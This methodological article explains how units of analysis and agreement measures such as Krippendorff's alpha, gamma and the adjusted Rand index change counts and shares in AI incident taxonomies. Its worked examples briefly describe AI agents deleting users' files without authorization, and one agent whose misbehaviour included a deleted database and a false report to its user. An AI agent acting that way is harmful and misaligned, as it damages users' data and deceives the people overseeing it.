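# How the choice of units shapes conclusions in AI risk taxonomies

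## What a unit is, and why agreement on labels does not settle it

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms, hazards and failures of artificial intelligence into categories. Researchers and public bodies use these taxonomies to count how many incidents occurred in a year or find which kind of failure is most common. Such counts depend on first deciding what to treat as a single incident or failure. If a faulty chatbot misleads a thousand people, an analyst could record one failure or a thousand, and the taxonomy's categories don't determine which.

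Content analysis, the branch of social science that turns texts and recordings into data, has terms for this decision. A unit is whatever the analyst counts as one item. Unitizing means deciding where one unit ends and the next begins, and which stretches of material to count at all. Coding means assigning a category to a unit already marked off. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) draws a similar line in text annotation between labeling units and the separate job of finding them, deciding how many there are and placing their boundaries.

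Some analysts of AI risk count incidents, which are events in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. Others count risk entries, which are rows in a database compiled from published documents, or safeguards, which are measures meant to reduce a risk. Still others count the errors of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of logged actions.

### Three operations

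In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) uses "unitizing" for three operations. The analyst first partitions the material into non-overlapping segments, then identifies which segments are units that bear on the research question, and finally categorizes those units. Using "unitizing" only for the first two operations and "coding" for the third makes it easier to trace the source of a disagreement.

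An analyst with a folder of complaints about AI products divides them into separate cases, sets aside those in which AI played no part, and labels the rest. A mistake in dividing the complaints changes the number of cases, and a mistake in selection adds or drops material. A wrong label moves a case from one category to another without changing the total.

Some material is already divided into units, and Krippendorff sees little difficulty in counting these natural units. Where there are none, analysts often use standard units, such as the page or the 30-second interval. These are easy to separate but may not fit the subject. For example, a 30-second interval of a radio talk show can cut a question off from its answer. Two coders using a stopwatch would agree on every boundary, but the data they produced would still be meaningless.

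The fit matters for coding too. *Segmenting the Data*, a chapter on the analysis of verbal data, illustrates this with a stream of passing pets. If each unit holds only part of an animal, coders will disagree over whether they see a cat or a dog, and they can't tell whether two pieces of cat come from the same cat. If a unit holds both a cat and a dog, coders who follow a rule such as "always code the cat" will count all the cats but undercount the dogs. Similarly, an incident record that covers a month of an agent's misbehaviour may contain both a deleted database and a false report to the user, but a single label will show only one of them.

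Harms from AI seldom come in natural units. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, drawing on their experience running a public archive of such harms. One of their cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were wrongly accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one event or as a separate incident for each family. The same question arises daily with popular language models, because even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of users in much the same way.

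### A worked example

Suppose a folder holds nine complaints. Six come from people who got the same wrong answer from a chatbot. The other three come from people whose files were deleted by AI agents without authorization, on three unrelated occasions that each harmed one person.

Coder A uses the person harmed as the unit and counts nine. Coder B uses the event as the unit and counts four, treating the repeated wrong answer as one event because it had one cause.

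| Unit | Wrong answers | Unauthorized deletions | Total | Wrong answers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person harmed | 6 | 3 | 9 | 67% |
| Event | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25% |

Coder A concludes that wrong answers are twice as common as deletions, and Coder B concludes that deletions are three times as common as wrong answers. Yet their labels match on every complaint. Both labeled the same six complaints "wrong answer" and the same three "deletion". A chance-corrected coefficient, which discounts the matches that guessing would produce, would also be 1, its maximum.

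The same thing happens in real annotation projects. Some researchers, lacking a measure designed for units, cut a text into small pieces, such as words or sentences, and compare the labels piece by piece. Mathet and colleagues point out that when one annotator has marked two adjoining units and another has marked a single unit of the same category over the same stretch, every piece matches, so the calculation misses their disagreement about how many units there are.

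Other projects avoid disagreement over boundaries by giving coders units that are already marked. In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) coded 101 long interviews about economic policy advice. Early trials went badly, partly because one coder would mark a single paragraph for a theme while the other also included the two or three paragraphs before it for context. They then had the principal investigator draw all the boundaries. He coded a transcript, removed his codes, and passed the bracketed text to his assistant, who coded the same passages. After several rounds of revision, the two matched on 54% of their codes overall and on 65% of the main ones.

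Those percentages measure how well two people agreed on labels for units that one person had marked. They don't measure whether a second investigator would have put the brackets in the same places. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that brackets might alert a coder to passages he would otherwise have skipped, but this worried them little because most of their trouble had been over how much text to include. The tradeoff was reasonable for their purpose, which was to retrieve every passage on a theme. An extra paragraph of context takes a reader a minute to read, but an extra unit changes the result when units are being counted.

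In *Exploring the Effects of Segmentation on Semi-Structured Interview Data*, Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis tested this point by keeping the labels fixed and changing only the segments. They coded 26 interviews with patients in Budapest, sentence by sentence, for beliefs about what causes illness, and mapped which beliefs each patient connected. Whether two beliefs count as connected depends on the stretch of talk the analyst searches, which might be the whole interview, one topic, or a window of four sentences. The researchers compared eight ways of segmenting with a ninth that they judged the best fit to the material.

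On average the maps hardly changed, and none of the eight alternatives had a correlation with the preferred version significantly below 0.90. For individual patients, however, the correlation fell below 0.90 in 97 of a possible 208 comparisons (eight alternatives for each of 26 patients), and in some it was as low as 0.20. Two people had also marked the shifts of topic by hand, and in one passage reproduced in the paper, one marked ten segments and the other four. Changing the segments can therefore overturn findings on particular cases while leaving the overall pattern largely the same. The experiment concerned connections between ideas in a small set of interviews, so it does not show how much a count of AI incidents would change.

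### Which conclusions move

Suppose a category contains *n* events, and each event harms *k* people on average. The count by event is *n* and the count by person is *n* × *k*. If *k* is the same in every category, switching from events to people multiplies every total by *k* but does not change the shares or the ranking. If *k* differs between categories, the shares change and the ranking can change too. The example has three times as many deletion events as wrong-answer events, so wrong answers lead by person only if each one harms more than three times as many people as a deletion does. If the chatbot had misled two people, deletions would have led on both counts. If it had misled three, the two categories would have tied on the count by person.

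Totals have no such protection, because every split or merger changes them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, while a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Different units may explain some of that gap, but the breadth of collection surely explains some too. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, whose coverage leans towards English-language media, whereas the OECD monitor gathers news automatically in many languages. No one can separate the two causes using the totals alone.

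Shares are less fragile than totals but harder to interpret. *Segmenting the Data* gives the example of a finding that 20% of what people said concerned fashion. That figure is easy to interpret if the segments are of similar size, but not if one excerpt runs to a few sentences and another to two pages. Each category's share also depends on the counts in the other categories. In the table above, the share of deletions falls from 75% to 33% when the unit changes from event to person, although both rows have three deletions.

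A ranking is robust when the gaps between categories are wide and *k* is fairly even. When two categories have nearly equal counts, a few splits will reverse their order.

Applying one counting rule throughout protects a trend only while *k* holds steady, and *k* tends to grow as a product gains users. Suppose the three deletions took place in January and the six wrong answers in February. Harm then doubled from three to six if the analyst counts people, but fell by two thirds, from three to one, if the analyst counts events. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The same increase would appear if the number of events stayed flat and editors made 55% more records per event on average. Nothing in Stanford HAI's account suggests that this happened, but the annual figures alone cannot rule it out.

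Changing the rule partway through a series has the same effect. In October 2026 a new version of the database's manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), stated explicitly that a record for a whole campaign may stand beside separate records for incidents within it, where the evidence supports both and each is useful on its own. Anyone who sums such records will count some of the same harm twice, and anyone comparing records from before and after that date needs to check whether editors were already doing this.

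Rates can vary the most with the choice of units, because the numerator and the denominator each have one. If an AI system makes three unauthorized deletions in 300 attempts at a task, the rate is 1% per attempt. If each attempt took 50 steps, the rate is 0.02% per step. Both rates are correct, but a reader can't meaningfully compare one developer's rate per attempt with another's rate per step.

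A claim that something has happened at least once does not depend on how the analyst splits or merges incidents. For example, it is true that an agent has deleted files without authorization whether the analyst counts three incidents or one. The analyst can still reject such a claim at the second of Krippendorff's operations by deciding that the case does not belong in the material.

### Why two counts differ

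Two analysts may report different numbers from the same material because they have different purposes, because the rule is unclear, or because someone applied a clear rule inconsistently. Only the last two are reliability problems.

Coder A might work for a consumer agency that needs to know how many people are owed a remedy, and Coder B for the engineers, who need to know how many faults to repair. The correct count is nine for the agency and four for the engineers. Further training would not make the coders' counts match, and forcing them to agree would give one of them the wrong count for their purpose. Their readers need to know the unit or see both counts.

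Even if both coders have the same purpose, the instruction "count each incident" leaves unclear whether an incident is a person harmed or a fault, so each coder supplies a definition, perhaps without noticing. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, though a clearer rule may measure something slightly different from what the analyst set out to study. *Segmenting the Data* recounts how the researcher Morris first defined a joke as a set of comments organized around a cohesive target, which took a great deal of judgment to apply. Morris later defined it as a comment that made the audience laugh, which took very little judgment but excluded jokes that fell flat.

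Finally, suppose the instruction is "one unit for each person harmed", and Coder B, late in the afternoon, merges two complaints that look alike. B has misapplied a sound rule. *Segmenting the Data* attributes disagreements under a clear rule to fatigue or inattention, which are easy to correct.

An unclear rule and a careless coder can produce the same disagreements. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff offers a partial way to tell them apart. He distinguishes stability, a coder's ability to repeat their own earlier results, from replicability, the ability of independent coders to reach the same results from the same written instructions. If a coder cannot reproduce their own boundaries a week later, inattention is a likely cause, although a vague rule can also make one person inconsistent. If two coders are each consistent but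 differ from each other, the likely cause is the instructions or a difference in what the coders know. The test works only if the coders do not confer. Krippendorff warns that settling doubts by consensus raises the apparent agreement without making the data more replicable. Campbell and colleagues, whose matching rose from 54% to 96% after discussion, accordingly reported the two figures under different names.

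Analysts disagree on whether a clear rule makes it unnecessary to test the units. *Segmenting the Data* says it does, and recommends treating the boundaries as a matter for coding wherever judgment is unavoidable. Judgment seems unavoidable for AI incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a new source to an existing record when it concerns the same underlying event, but editors must still decide whether two events are the same. They advise editors who are unsure to seek review instead of guessing, and they permit departures from the rules where strict application would make a record less accurate. These provisions are sensible for an archive, but they mean that the number of incidents depends partly on editors' judgment. Agreement on the labels cannot show whether other editors would have arrived at the same number.

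## Measuring whether people draw the same units

Content analysts have had a measure of agreement on units since 1950, when the social scientist Harold Guetzkow proposed comparing how many units two people find. If one coder finds *a* units and the other finds *b*, with *a* the larger number, Guetzkow's coefficient is

U = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

U is 0 when the two counts are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. In the folder of nine complaints, where Coder A counted nine people and Coder B counted four events, U is 5/13, or 0.38.

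Krippendorff objects that this coefficient doesn't show what the coders counted. Two analysts who each mark ten passages in a transcript get a U of 0 even if none of the passages match. A low U is therefore very weak evidence that coders drew the same units, though a high U does show that they drew different ones. U is still worth calculating because it needs only two totals.

Krippendorff traces a later index to Osgood in 1959 and Holsti in 1969. It is a percentage that reflects whether two coders selected the same units from a predefined set. It cannot handle units that overlap but don't match exactly, and it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

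### From labels to stretches of text

Krippendorff's alpha does allow for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

where *D*o is the disagreement observed and *D*e is the disagreement that chance would produce. *Achieving Reliability*, a later chapter of the textbook that contains *Segmenting the Data*, works through a small case. Two coders sort 16 segments into four categories and disagree on two of them, so *D*o is 2/16, or 0.125. To estimate chance, the analyst pools the 32 labels and asks how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The pool holds 6, 12, 10 and 4 labels of the four kinds, so two random labels would differ 73% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.125/0.734, or 0.83, just above the 0.80 that Krippendorff treats as the standard.

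This version of alpha requires units that someone has already marked off. For unitizing, Krippendorff kept the formula but changed how disagreement is measured, so that it depends on the lengths of the stretches where two observers differ.

In his example, two observers mark nine units on a continuum of length 76, which can be pictured as a text of 76 lines, and give each unit a code from 1 to 5. The lengths below follow from the totals in his calculations. The same column may show different observers in different rows.

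| How the units meet | One observer | The other observer | Lines both marked | Lines only one marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 lines, code 1 | 15 lines, code 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 10 lines, code 2 | 5 lines, code 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lone unit | 3 lines, code 5 | nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Partial overlap | 13 lines, code 3 | 15 lines, code 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Exact match | 5 lines, code 4 | 5 lines, code 4 | 5 | 0 |

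Both observers leave the other 20 lines blank.

Krippendorff's coefficient for agreement on units and labels together is 0.488. For each row, he adds the lines that only one observer marked to the lines that both marked but coded differently. A lone unit counts double. The five rows give 0, 10, 6, 23 and 0, which average 7.8. To estimate the difference expected by chance, he pairs every unit with every other unit, whoever marked it, slides one past the other through all their possible overlaps, and averages the differences. That gives 15.24, so the coefficient is 1 − 7.8/15.24. It leaves out the text that both observers left blank.

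Agreement on the units alone is 0.515. This calculation also ignores the codes, so the ten lines with conflicting codes no longer count as disagreement. The observed average falls to 5.8 and the expected average to 11.95. Krippendorff considers the difference between 0.515 and 0.488 insignificant. If it had been larger, he would have concluded that the observers categorized units less reliably than they identified them.

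The coefficient for the whole continuum is 0.343. It treats "blank" as one more category and compares the observers line by line. They disagree on 36 of the 76 lines, or 47%, compared with the 72% expected by chance. Because the coefficient adds up lengths, it largely ignores whether a stretch with one code is a single unit or several adjoining ones.

Agreement on which lines are relevant, meaning that they belong to some unit, is 0.337. The observers disagree on 26 lines, or 34%, compared with 52% expected by chance. The calculation ignores every code, and it too barely depends on how the relevant lines are divided into units.

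Alpha for the labels on shared units covers only the 30 lines that both observers marked, leaving out text that one or both left blank. The observers' codes conflict on ten of these lines, and chance would give about 18.5 conflicts, so alpha is 0.459 if the codes are unordered categories. If the codes are points on a scale, such as severity from 1 to 5, confusing a 1 with a 2 is a smaller error than confusing a 1 with a 4. The only conflicts were between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3, so alpha rises to 0.744. Most categories in an AI risk taxonomy have no such order, so 0.459 is the relevant figure for them. The 30 lines are 39% of the text, although Krippendorff's page has 29%, apparently a slip.

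Krippendorff says that data like these would not be acceptable by any standard, but they would look fairly respectable in a paper that reported only the 0.744.

Two changes to the example show which coefficients are useful for counting units. In the first, an observer splits the first 15-line unit into two adjoining units of eight and seven lines with the same code. In the second, the text gains 24 lines that both observers leave blank. Krippendorff did not calculate these cases, but his formulas give the following values.

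| Coefficient | Original example | One unit split in two | 24 blank lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and labels together | 0.488 | 0.337 | 0.488 |
| Units alone | 0.515 | 0.311 | 0.515 |
| Whole continuum | 0.343 | 0.340 | 0.420 |
| Relevant against irrelevant matter | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| Labels on shared units (unordered) | 0.459 | 0.439 | 0.459 |

A single split sharply lowers the two coefficients in the top rows and barely changes the rest, so an analyst checking whether a count is reproducible should use one of those two. The coefficients for the whole continuum and for relevant matter also rise when the analyst adds text that nobody would mark. Two teams with equally consistent coders could therefore get different scores because one team searched longer documents.

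Anyone comparing scores across studies should also check which version of the formula each study used. Krippendorff withdrew a simplified coefficient from the first printing of his 2013 textbook after three researchers in Caen, including Mathet and Widlöcher, found that some disagreements did not change its value.

Free software now calculates the coefficients. Mathet (2016), in *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, explains that the program resamples the data to put a range around each coefficient, which helps when a test has only a few dozen units. The program rejects any file in which one coder's units overlap, so it can't be used when a coder marks a whole campaign as one unit and also marks an incident within it, as the editors of the AI Incident Database may now do.

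### Matching units before scoring them

Gamma, the measure that Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier published in 2015, does allow units from the same annotator to overlap. It also starts by matching one annotator's units to the other's, whereas Krippendorff's coefficients compare every pair of units that intersect.

The measure assigns a penalty to each possible match between units. The penalty is zero if two units have the same boundaries and category, and it rises as their boundaries move apart or if their categories differ. An unmatched unit gets a fixed penalty, usually 1. To calculate the boundary penalty, the measure adds the distance between the two starting points to the distance between the two endpoints, divides the sum by the combined length of the units, and squares the result.

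One observer split the 15-line unit into pieces of eight and seven lines. Matching the whole unit with the eight-line piece gives a penalty of (7/23)², or 0.09, and leaving the seven-line piece unmatched adds 1. Matching it with the seven-line piece gives a penalty of (8/22)², or 0.13, and leaving the eight-line piece unmatched also adds 1. Gamma uses the set of matches with the lowest total penalty for the whole text, so it pairs the 15-line unit with the eight-line piece. The score is again one minus the ratio of observed to expected, where the expected penalty comes from randomly rearranged annotations.

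For someone counting incidents or errors, the list of matches can be more useful than the score because it identifies the surplus units, and a team can then check which rule produced them. The score depends on the fixed penalty for unmatched units and on how much weight the analyst gives categories relative to positions, so two gamma scores are comparable only if they use the same settings.

Some projects need only the boundaries between units. In text segmentation, for example, annotators divide a whole text into consecutive sections, such as a conversation into topics. Carletta pointed out in 1996 that annotators can be treated as coding each possible boundary site "yes" or "no", which lets researchers use ordinary agreement measures. Correcting for chance is especially important here because most sites are not boundaries. If a text has 100 possible sites and two annotators each mark five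 different ones, they agree on 90% of sites without sharing any boundaries. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient, is −0.05, slightly below the 0 expected by chance.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) uses a related method on Sumerian literary texts that the same readers annotated several times. It maps segments of different sizes onto small shared units, such as lines, so that the readings can be compared. The readers reproduced their boundaries better than their labels. Agreement on units does not guarantee agreement on labels, or vice versa.

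A yes-or-no test treats a boundary that is one sentence off as a complete miss. Boundary Edit Distance (Fournier, 2013) counts the fewest edits needed to turn one segmentation into the other and allows for near misses. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics for language research, reports that researchers often consider Boundary Edit Distance more robust than gamma for segmenting discourse or dialogue, where boundaries are fuzzy.

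### Reports grouped into incidents

All of these measures assume that the material lies along a line. The editor of an incident archive instead decides which reports (news articles, posts and other source documents) describe the same incident. Reports about one incident may arrive months apart with others in between, so a unit's length and boundaries have no meaning here.

Measures for comparing clusters use pairs of reports instead of counts. For each pair, an editor has either put both reports in the same incident or kept them apart. Suppose Editor 1 groups six reports as ABC, DE and F, and Editor 2 groups them as AB, CD and EF. Both editors count three incidents, so Guetzkow's U is 0 even though their groupings differ.

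Editor 1 joined four pairs of reports (AB, AC, BC and DE) and Editor 2 joined three (AB, CD and EF). They share only AB. If Editor 1's grouping is the reference, Editor 2's pairwise precision is 1/3, the share of Editor 2's pairs that Editor 1 also joined, and the pairwise recall is 1/4, the share of Editor 1's pairs that Editor 2 also joined. Low precision indicates that an editor merges reports the reference keeps apart, and low recall indicates that an editor separates reports the reference joins. Editor 2 does both, and the two kinds of error cancel out in the total number of groups.

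Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, and neither does the simplest single score, the Rand index. It is the share of all pairs that both editors joined or both kept apart. Six reports make 15 pairs, and the editors agree on ten, since both joined AB and both kept the same nine pairs apart. That gives a tolerable-sounding 0.67, most of which comes from pairs that almost any grouping would keep apart.

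The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

adjusted Rand index = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs that both editors joined, which is 1. *E* is the number we would expect both to join if each kept the same incident sizes but assigned the reports at random, which is 4 × 3 / 15, or 0.8. *M* is the average number of pairs an editor joined, which is (4 + 3) / 2, or 3.5. The index is (1 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8), or 0.07, so the editors agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

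Now add an Editor 3, who joins A and B but records every other report as a separate incident.

| Grouping | Incidents | Pairs joined | Precision | Recall | Guetzkow's U | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 (reference): ABC, DE, F | 3 | 4 | | | | |
| Editor 2: AB, CD, EF | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Editor 3: AB, C, D, E, F | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

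Editor 2's total matches Editor 1's and Editor 3's does not, but Editor 3's grouping of the reports is closer to Editor 1's. Editor 3 never joined two reports that Editor 1 kept apart, and only requires more evidence before joining any. A written rule about how much evidence to require might bring the two into agreement. Editors 1 and 2 disagree about which events took place, and comparing their totals would not reveal this.

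Six reports are far too few for a real test, since moving one report can change the index a lot. In larger archives, a pairwise score can be high because the editors agreed about one famous case. An incident with *r* reports contains *r*(*r* − 1)/2 pairs, so a single incident with 50 reports contributes 1,225 pairs, while 100 incidents with two reports each contribute 100 pairs in total. To guard against this, an analyst can calculate precision and recall for each report and average them, or leave out the largest incidents and check whether the score stays similar.

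### Kappa on the units both coders kept

Clustering measures also assume that the editors started with the same reports. If one editor rejected a report as unrelated to AI, the comparison leaves it out. The usual way of measuring agreement on labels also leaves out such reports, which can hide most of the disagreement.

Suppose two coders search an archive of 1,000 articles, each describing a different event, for AI incidents. Coder A finds 40, Coder B finds 35, and 20 are on both lists. Both coders label each of those 20 as "malfunction" or "misuse", and they agree on 19. If each coder uses the two labels about equally often, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.90, a figure few reviewers would question.

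But the coders found 55 incidents between them, and only 20 of these were identified by both. If all of A's other 20 incidents are malfunctions and all of B's other 15 are misuse, malfunctions make up about 75% of A's list and 26% of B's. The kappa of 0.90 would be the same whatever those 35 incidents were, because it is calculated only from the 20 shared incidents.

Researchers restrict kappa in this way because it needs a label from each coder for every unit, and a coder who never marked a unit has no label to compare. In this example, they can fix the problem by calculating a separate kappa for selection, treating all 1,000 articles as candidates. Both coders accept 20 articles, both reject 945, and they disagree on 35. They agree on 96.5% of the articles, but kappa is only 0.52 because both coders reject nearly all of them. Comparing this with the kappa of 0.90 for labels shows that the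 coders agree less on which articles to include than on how to label them. If the material has no list of candidates, as with a continuous text, the analyst can't count the places that both coders passed over and needs alpha for unitizing or gamma instead.

*HUME* (2016) describes a way of evaluating machine translation in which people judge a sentence one unit of meaning at a time. Annotators left some units unannotated, often by accident, and the researchers calculated kappa only on units that more than one person had annotated, so the omissions did not affect the score. Kappa was also considerably higher for all units combined than for either of the two types of unit separately. The two types had different sets of labels, and most disagreements were between labels in the same set.

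*Achieving Reliability* recommends giving the second coder text already divided into segments. It also tells analysts to exclude uncoded segments from the agreement calculation, because a spreadsheet would otherwise count two blank cells as a match. This makes sense for passages both coders were told to skip, such as an interviewer's questions. But if only one coder left a segment blank, excluding it removes a disagreement from the calculation.

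### How Campbell and colleagues handled interviews

The interview study by Campbell and colleagues, in which the principal investigator drew all the brackets, shows why agreement on units is hard to measure. Their formula divided the number of times both coders applied a code to the same bracket by the number of times either coder applied it. A code that only one coder applied therefore lowered the agreement figure, so their 54% is stricter than it looks.

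They did not correct for chance. One of their reasons, that alpha assumes every code is equally likely, was mistaken. Alpha estimates chance from the labels the coders used, as the example of the 16 segments shows. Their better reason was that most passages received several codes at once, and some agreement statistics accept only one. By then, however, Krippendorff's *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) had described a tool that handles both multiple interpretations and the identification of units in continuous text. He has acknowledged that the complexity of his original unitizing coefficient discouraged people from using it.

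The two coders resolved 91% of their differences through discussion, and the assistant gave way in 69% of those cases. The researchers admit that it is probably impossible to know how much this was due to the professor's better knowledge of the subject and how much to his position. They judged that deference was not a serious problem because the professor gave way nearly a third of the time. The assistant had no similar chance to dispute the brackets before coding them.

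Campbell and colleagues also asked the researchers on seven other interview projects what they did. The projects that had tried to establish reliability had run into the same difficulty. Most of them decided case by case whether two passages with different boundaries were close enough to count as a match, which lets analysts settle disagreements about units informally before they calculate reliability. One large project used the printed page as its unit instead.

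Their article proposes two tests for future work. In the first, two principal investigators would each bracket the same transcript and compare the results, which would measure unitizing directly. In the second, they would code a transcript twice, once with narrow brackets and once with brackets that include the surrounding context. A large difference between the two scores would mean that agreement on labels depends partly on the choice of units.

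### Should units emerge in reading?

Many qualitative researchers would object to fixing the units before coding starts. Kurasaki (2000), in *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data*, argues that people "do not speak in text units". They digress, backtrack and mix themes. Dividing the transcript beforehand risks separating statements from their context and requires the researcher to interpret the material before the coders see it. Kurasaki instead let the coders mark passages in free-flowing text.

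*Achieving Reliability* describes, without endorsing, the more radical position that the researcher is the measuring instrument. Someone who has spent months in a setting may see divisions in the material that an outsider cannot, so on this view it makes little sense to test whether the outsider would draw the same ones. Other qualitative researchers compare their coding but treat disagreement as a source of ideas about the material.

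Krippendorff accepts that selecting key quotations or highlighting relevant passages is a natural way to understand a larger narrative, but he objects that researchers then draw inferences from these units without testing whether anyone else would find them. He blames this largely on the lack of suitable measures, which his coefficients are meant to supply. The coefficients work for units of any length at any point in the text, so two people can read independently, mark units as they find them, and compare them afterwards. In his note for ATLAS.ti users, he adds that unreliable data make it difficult for other scholars to interpret published findings or build on them.

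This answers Kurasaki's concern, since nobody has to divide the text in advance. It applies less to researchers who offer a personal interpretation and never claim that others would reach it. But most people who use a published count of AI incidents will not read the reports behind it. They cannot judge the editor's divisions for themselves, so they depend on someone having checked whether a second editor would make the same ones.

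## Testing whether a finding survives a change of units

Agreement between two coders on units shows that they can follow the same rule, but another sensible rule might have produced a different finding. In the folder of nine complaints, two coders could agree on every unit and find that the share of wrong answers is 67% if both counted people, or 25% if both counted events.

Coders can also disagree about units without affecting the finding. Suppose one coder splits freely and records 60 malfunctions and 20 cases of misuse, while another merges freely and records 30 and 10. Guetzkow's U is 40/120, or 0.33, so the totals are too unreliable to use. Yet both coders find that malfunctions are three times as common as misuse.

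An analyst needs a separate test to see whether a finding depends on the choice of units. The analyst counts the same material again under different rules and checks whether the finding holds. One person can do this if the records are detailed enough to regroup.

### Recounting one archive eight ways

Suppose an analyst has 100 reports, 80 from a news archive and 20 from a consumer group, with no event appearing in both. Every report concerns either fraud committed with AI or a malfunction. The analyst counts events, merging two reports only if they name the same victim and date. The analyst finds 42 frauds and 36 malfunctions, and concludes that most events (54%) are fraud.

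The analyst first tests the finding by recounting with finer and coarser units. The share of fraud rises to 64% if every report is a unit and falls to 40% if all events with the same perpetrator or technical fault form one unit.

Next, the analyst keeps the event as the unit but loosens the merging rule, so that two reports count as one event if they involve the same system in the same week. The share is now 46%.

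The analyst then weights the two sources equally. Under the original rule, fraud makes up 60% of the news archive's events and 33% of the consumer group's, for an average of 47%.

Finally, the analyst combines every counting rule with both ways of weighting.

| Counting rule | News archive (fraud, malfunction) | Consumer group (fraud, malfunction) | Fraud as a share of all units | Average fraud share per source |
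|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each report | 56, 24 | 8, 12 | 64% | 55% |
| Event, strict merging | 36, 24 | 6, 12 | 54% | 47% |
| Event, loose merging | 22, 22 | 5, 10 | 46% | 42% |
| Perpetrator or fault | 12, 18 | 4, 6 | 40% | 40% |

Fraud's share of incidents ranges from 40% to 64% across the eight results and exceeds half in only three. The results therefore don't support the claim that most incidents are fraud, but they do support the weaker claim that at least two fifths are. The share probably varies so much because the news archive contains many reports about the same few scams, since merging cuts the archive's frauds from 56 to 12 but its malfunctions only from 24 to 18.

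Testing one change at a time could have missed some of this. An analyst who counted reports and changed only the weighting would have seen fraud's share fall from 64% to 55% and concluded that fraud was still the majority. Applying the same weighting to strictly merged events takes fraud's share below half.

### Why the two shares differ

The gap between the last two columns follows a simple formula. Suppose there are several sources, and source *i* has *n*ᵢ units, of which a share *p*ᵢ concern a given topic. The share over all units is the total number of units on the topic divided by the total number of units. Dividing both totals by the number of sources gives

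share over all units = mean(*np*) / mean(*n*)

The covariance of size and share, which measures whether larger sources tend to have higher shares, is

cov(*n*, *p*) = mean(*np*) − mean(*n*) × mean(*p*)

Rearranging this for mean(*np*) and substituting it into the first equation gives

share over all units − average share per source = cov(*n*, *p*) / mean(*n*)

The covariance here divides by the number of sources. Some spreadsheet functions divide by one less than that, which gives the wrong gap.

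For example, one risk framework might have 90 entries, 30% of them on a topic, and another might have 10 entries, 70% of them on the same topic. Together they would have 27 + 7 = 34 entries on the topic out of 100, or 34%, but the average share per framework would be 50%. The mean size is 50 entries, so the large framework is 40 entries above the mean size and 20 percentage points below the mean share, while the small one is 40 entries below and 20 points above. The covariance between size and share is therefore −40 × 0.20 = −8. Dividing by the mean size of 50 gives −0.16, which is the 16-point gap between 34% and 50%.

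The gap disappears if the sources are all the same size, if they all have the same share, or if size and share are uncorrelated. In the last row of the fraud table both sources have a share of 40%, so the weighting makes no difference.

In *Why context should not count*, the political scientist King (1996) discusses two statistics for US House elections: the Democratic share of all votes cast nationwide and the average of the Democratic shares in each district. If people vote the same way wherever the lines are drawn, redrawing the districts changes the average but not the nationwide share. King does not conclude that researchers should always use the nationwide share, because someone studying the effects of district lines needs a statistic that responds to them. He treats the gap between the two figures as one measure of those effects.

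A topic's share of all entries describes the pooled list, while its average share across frameworks describes how much of a typical framework's list covers the topic. The choice between these measures matters for any database that pools entries from documents of very different lengths, as the MIT AI Risk Repository does.

King's comparison is simpler than the one for risk frameworks because voters can't be divided into smaller units, while a framework's entries can. If the large framework split every entry in two, the share over all entries would fall from 34% to 32%, and the equally weighted average would stay at 50%. If it split only the entries on the topic, the share would rise to 48% and the average to 58%. Equal weighting therefore corrects for a framework that divides all its entries more finely, but not for one that divides only some topics more finely.

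Averaging also gives small documents a lot of influence. Recoding one entry in the ten-entry framework moves the average by five points, but moves the share over all entries by one point.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have known about a similar difficulty since the 1930s, and call it the modifiable areal unit problem. A census collects data from households but publishes them for tracts, counties or states, whose borders could have been drawn elsewhere. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, distinguishes the scale effect, in which results change as units become larger or smaller, from the zoning effect, in which results change because the borders move, even if the number of units stays about the same. Editors 1 and 2 differed in zoning, since each grouped six reports into three incidents but chose different groups.

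Wong illustrates both effects with the 2000 census of Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents were non-white. The average non-white share was 72% across the city's 188 census tracts, 72% across its 433 smaller block groups, and 56% across 27 zip code areas. The covariance formula implies that more populous tracts tended to have lower non-white shares, and more populous zip code areas higher ones. The proportion of elderly residents stayed between 11.5% and 13.1% throughout. A change of units can therefore greatly alter one finding and barely affect another from the same census.

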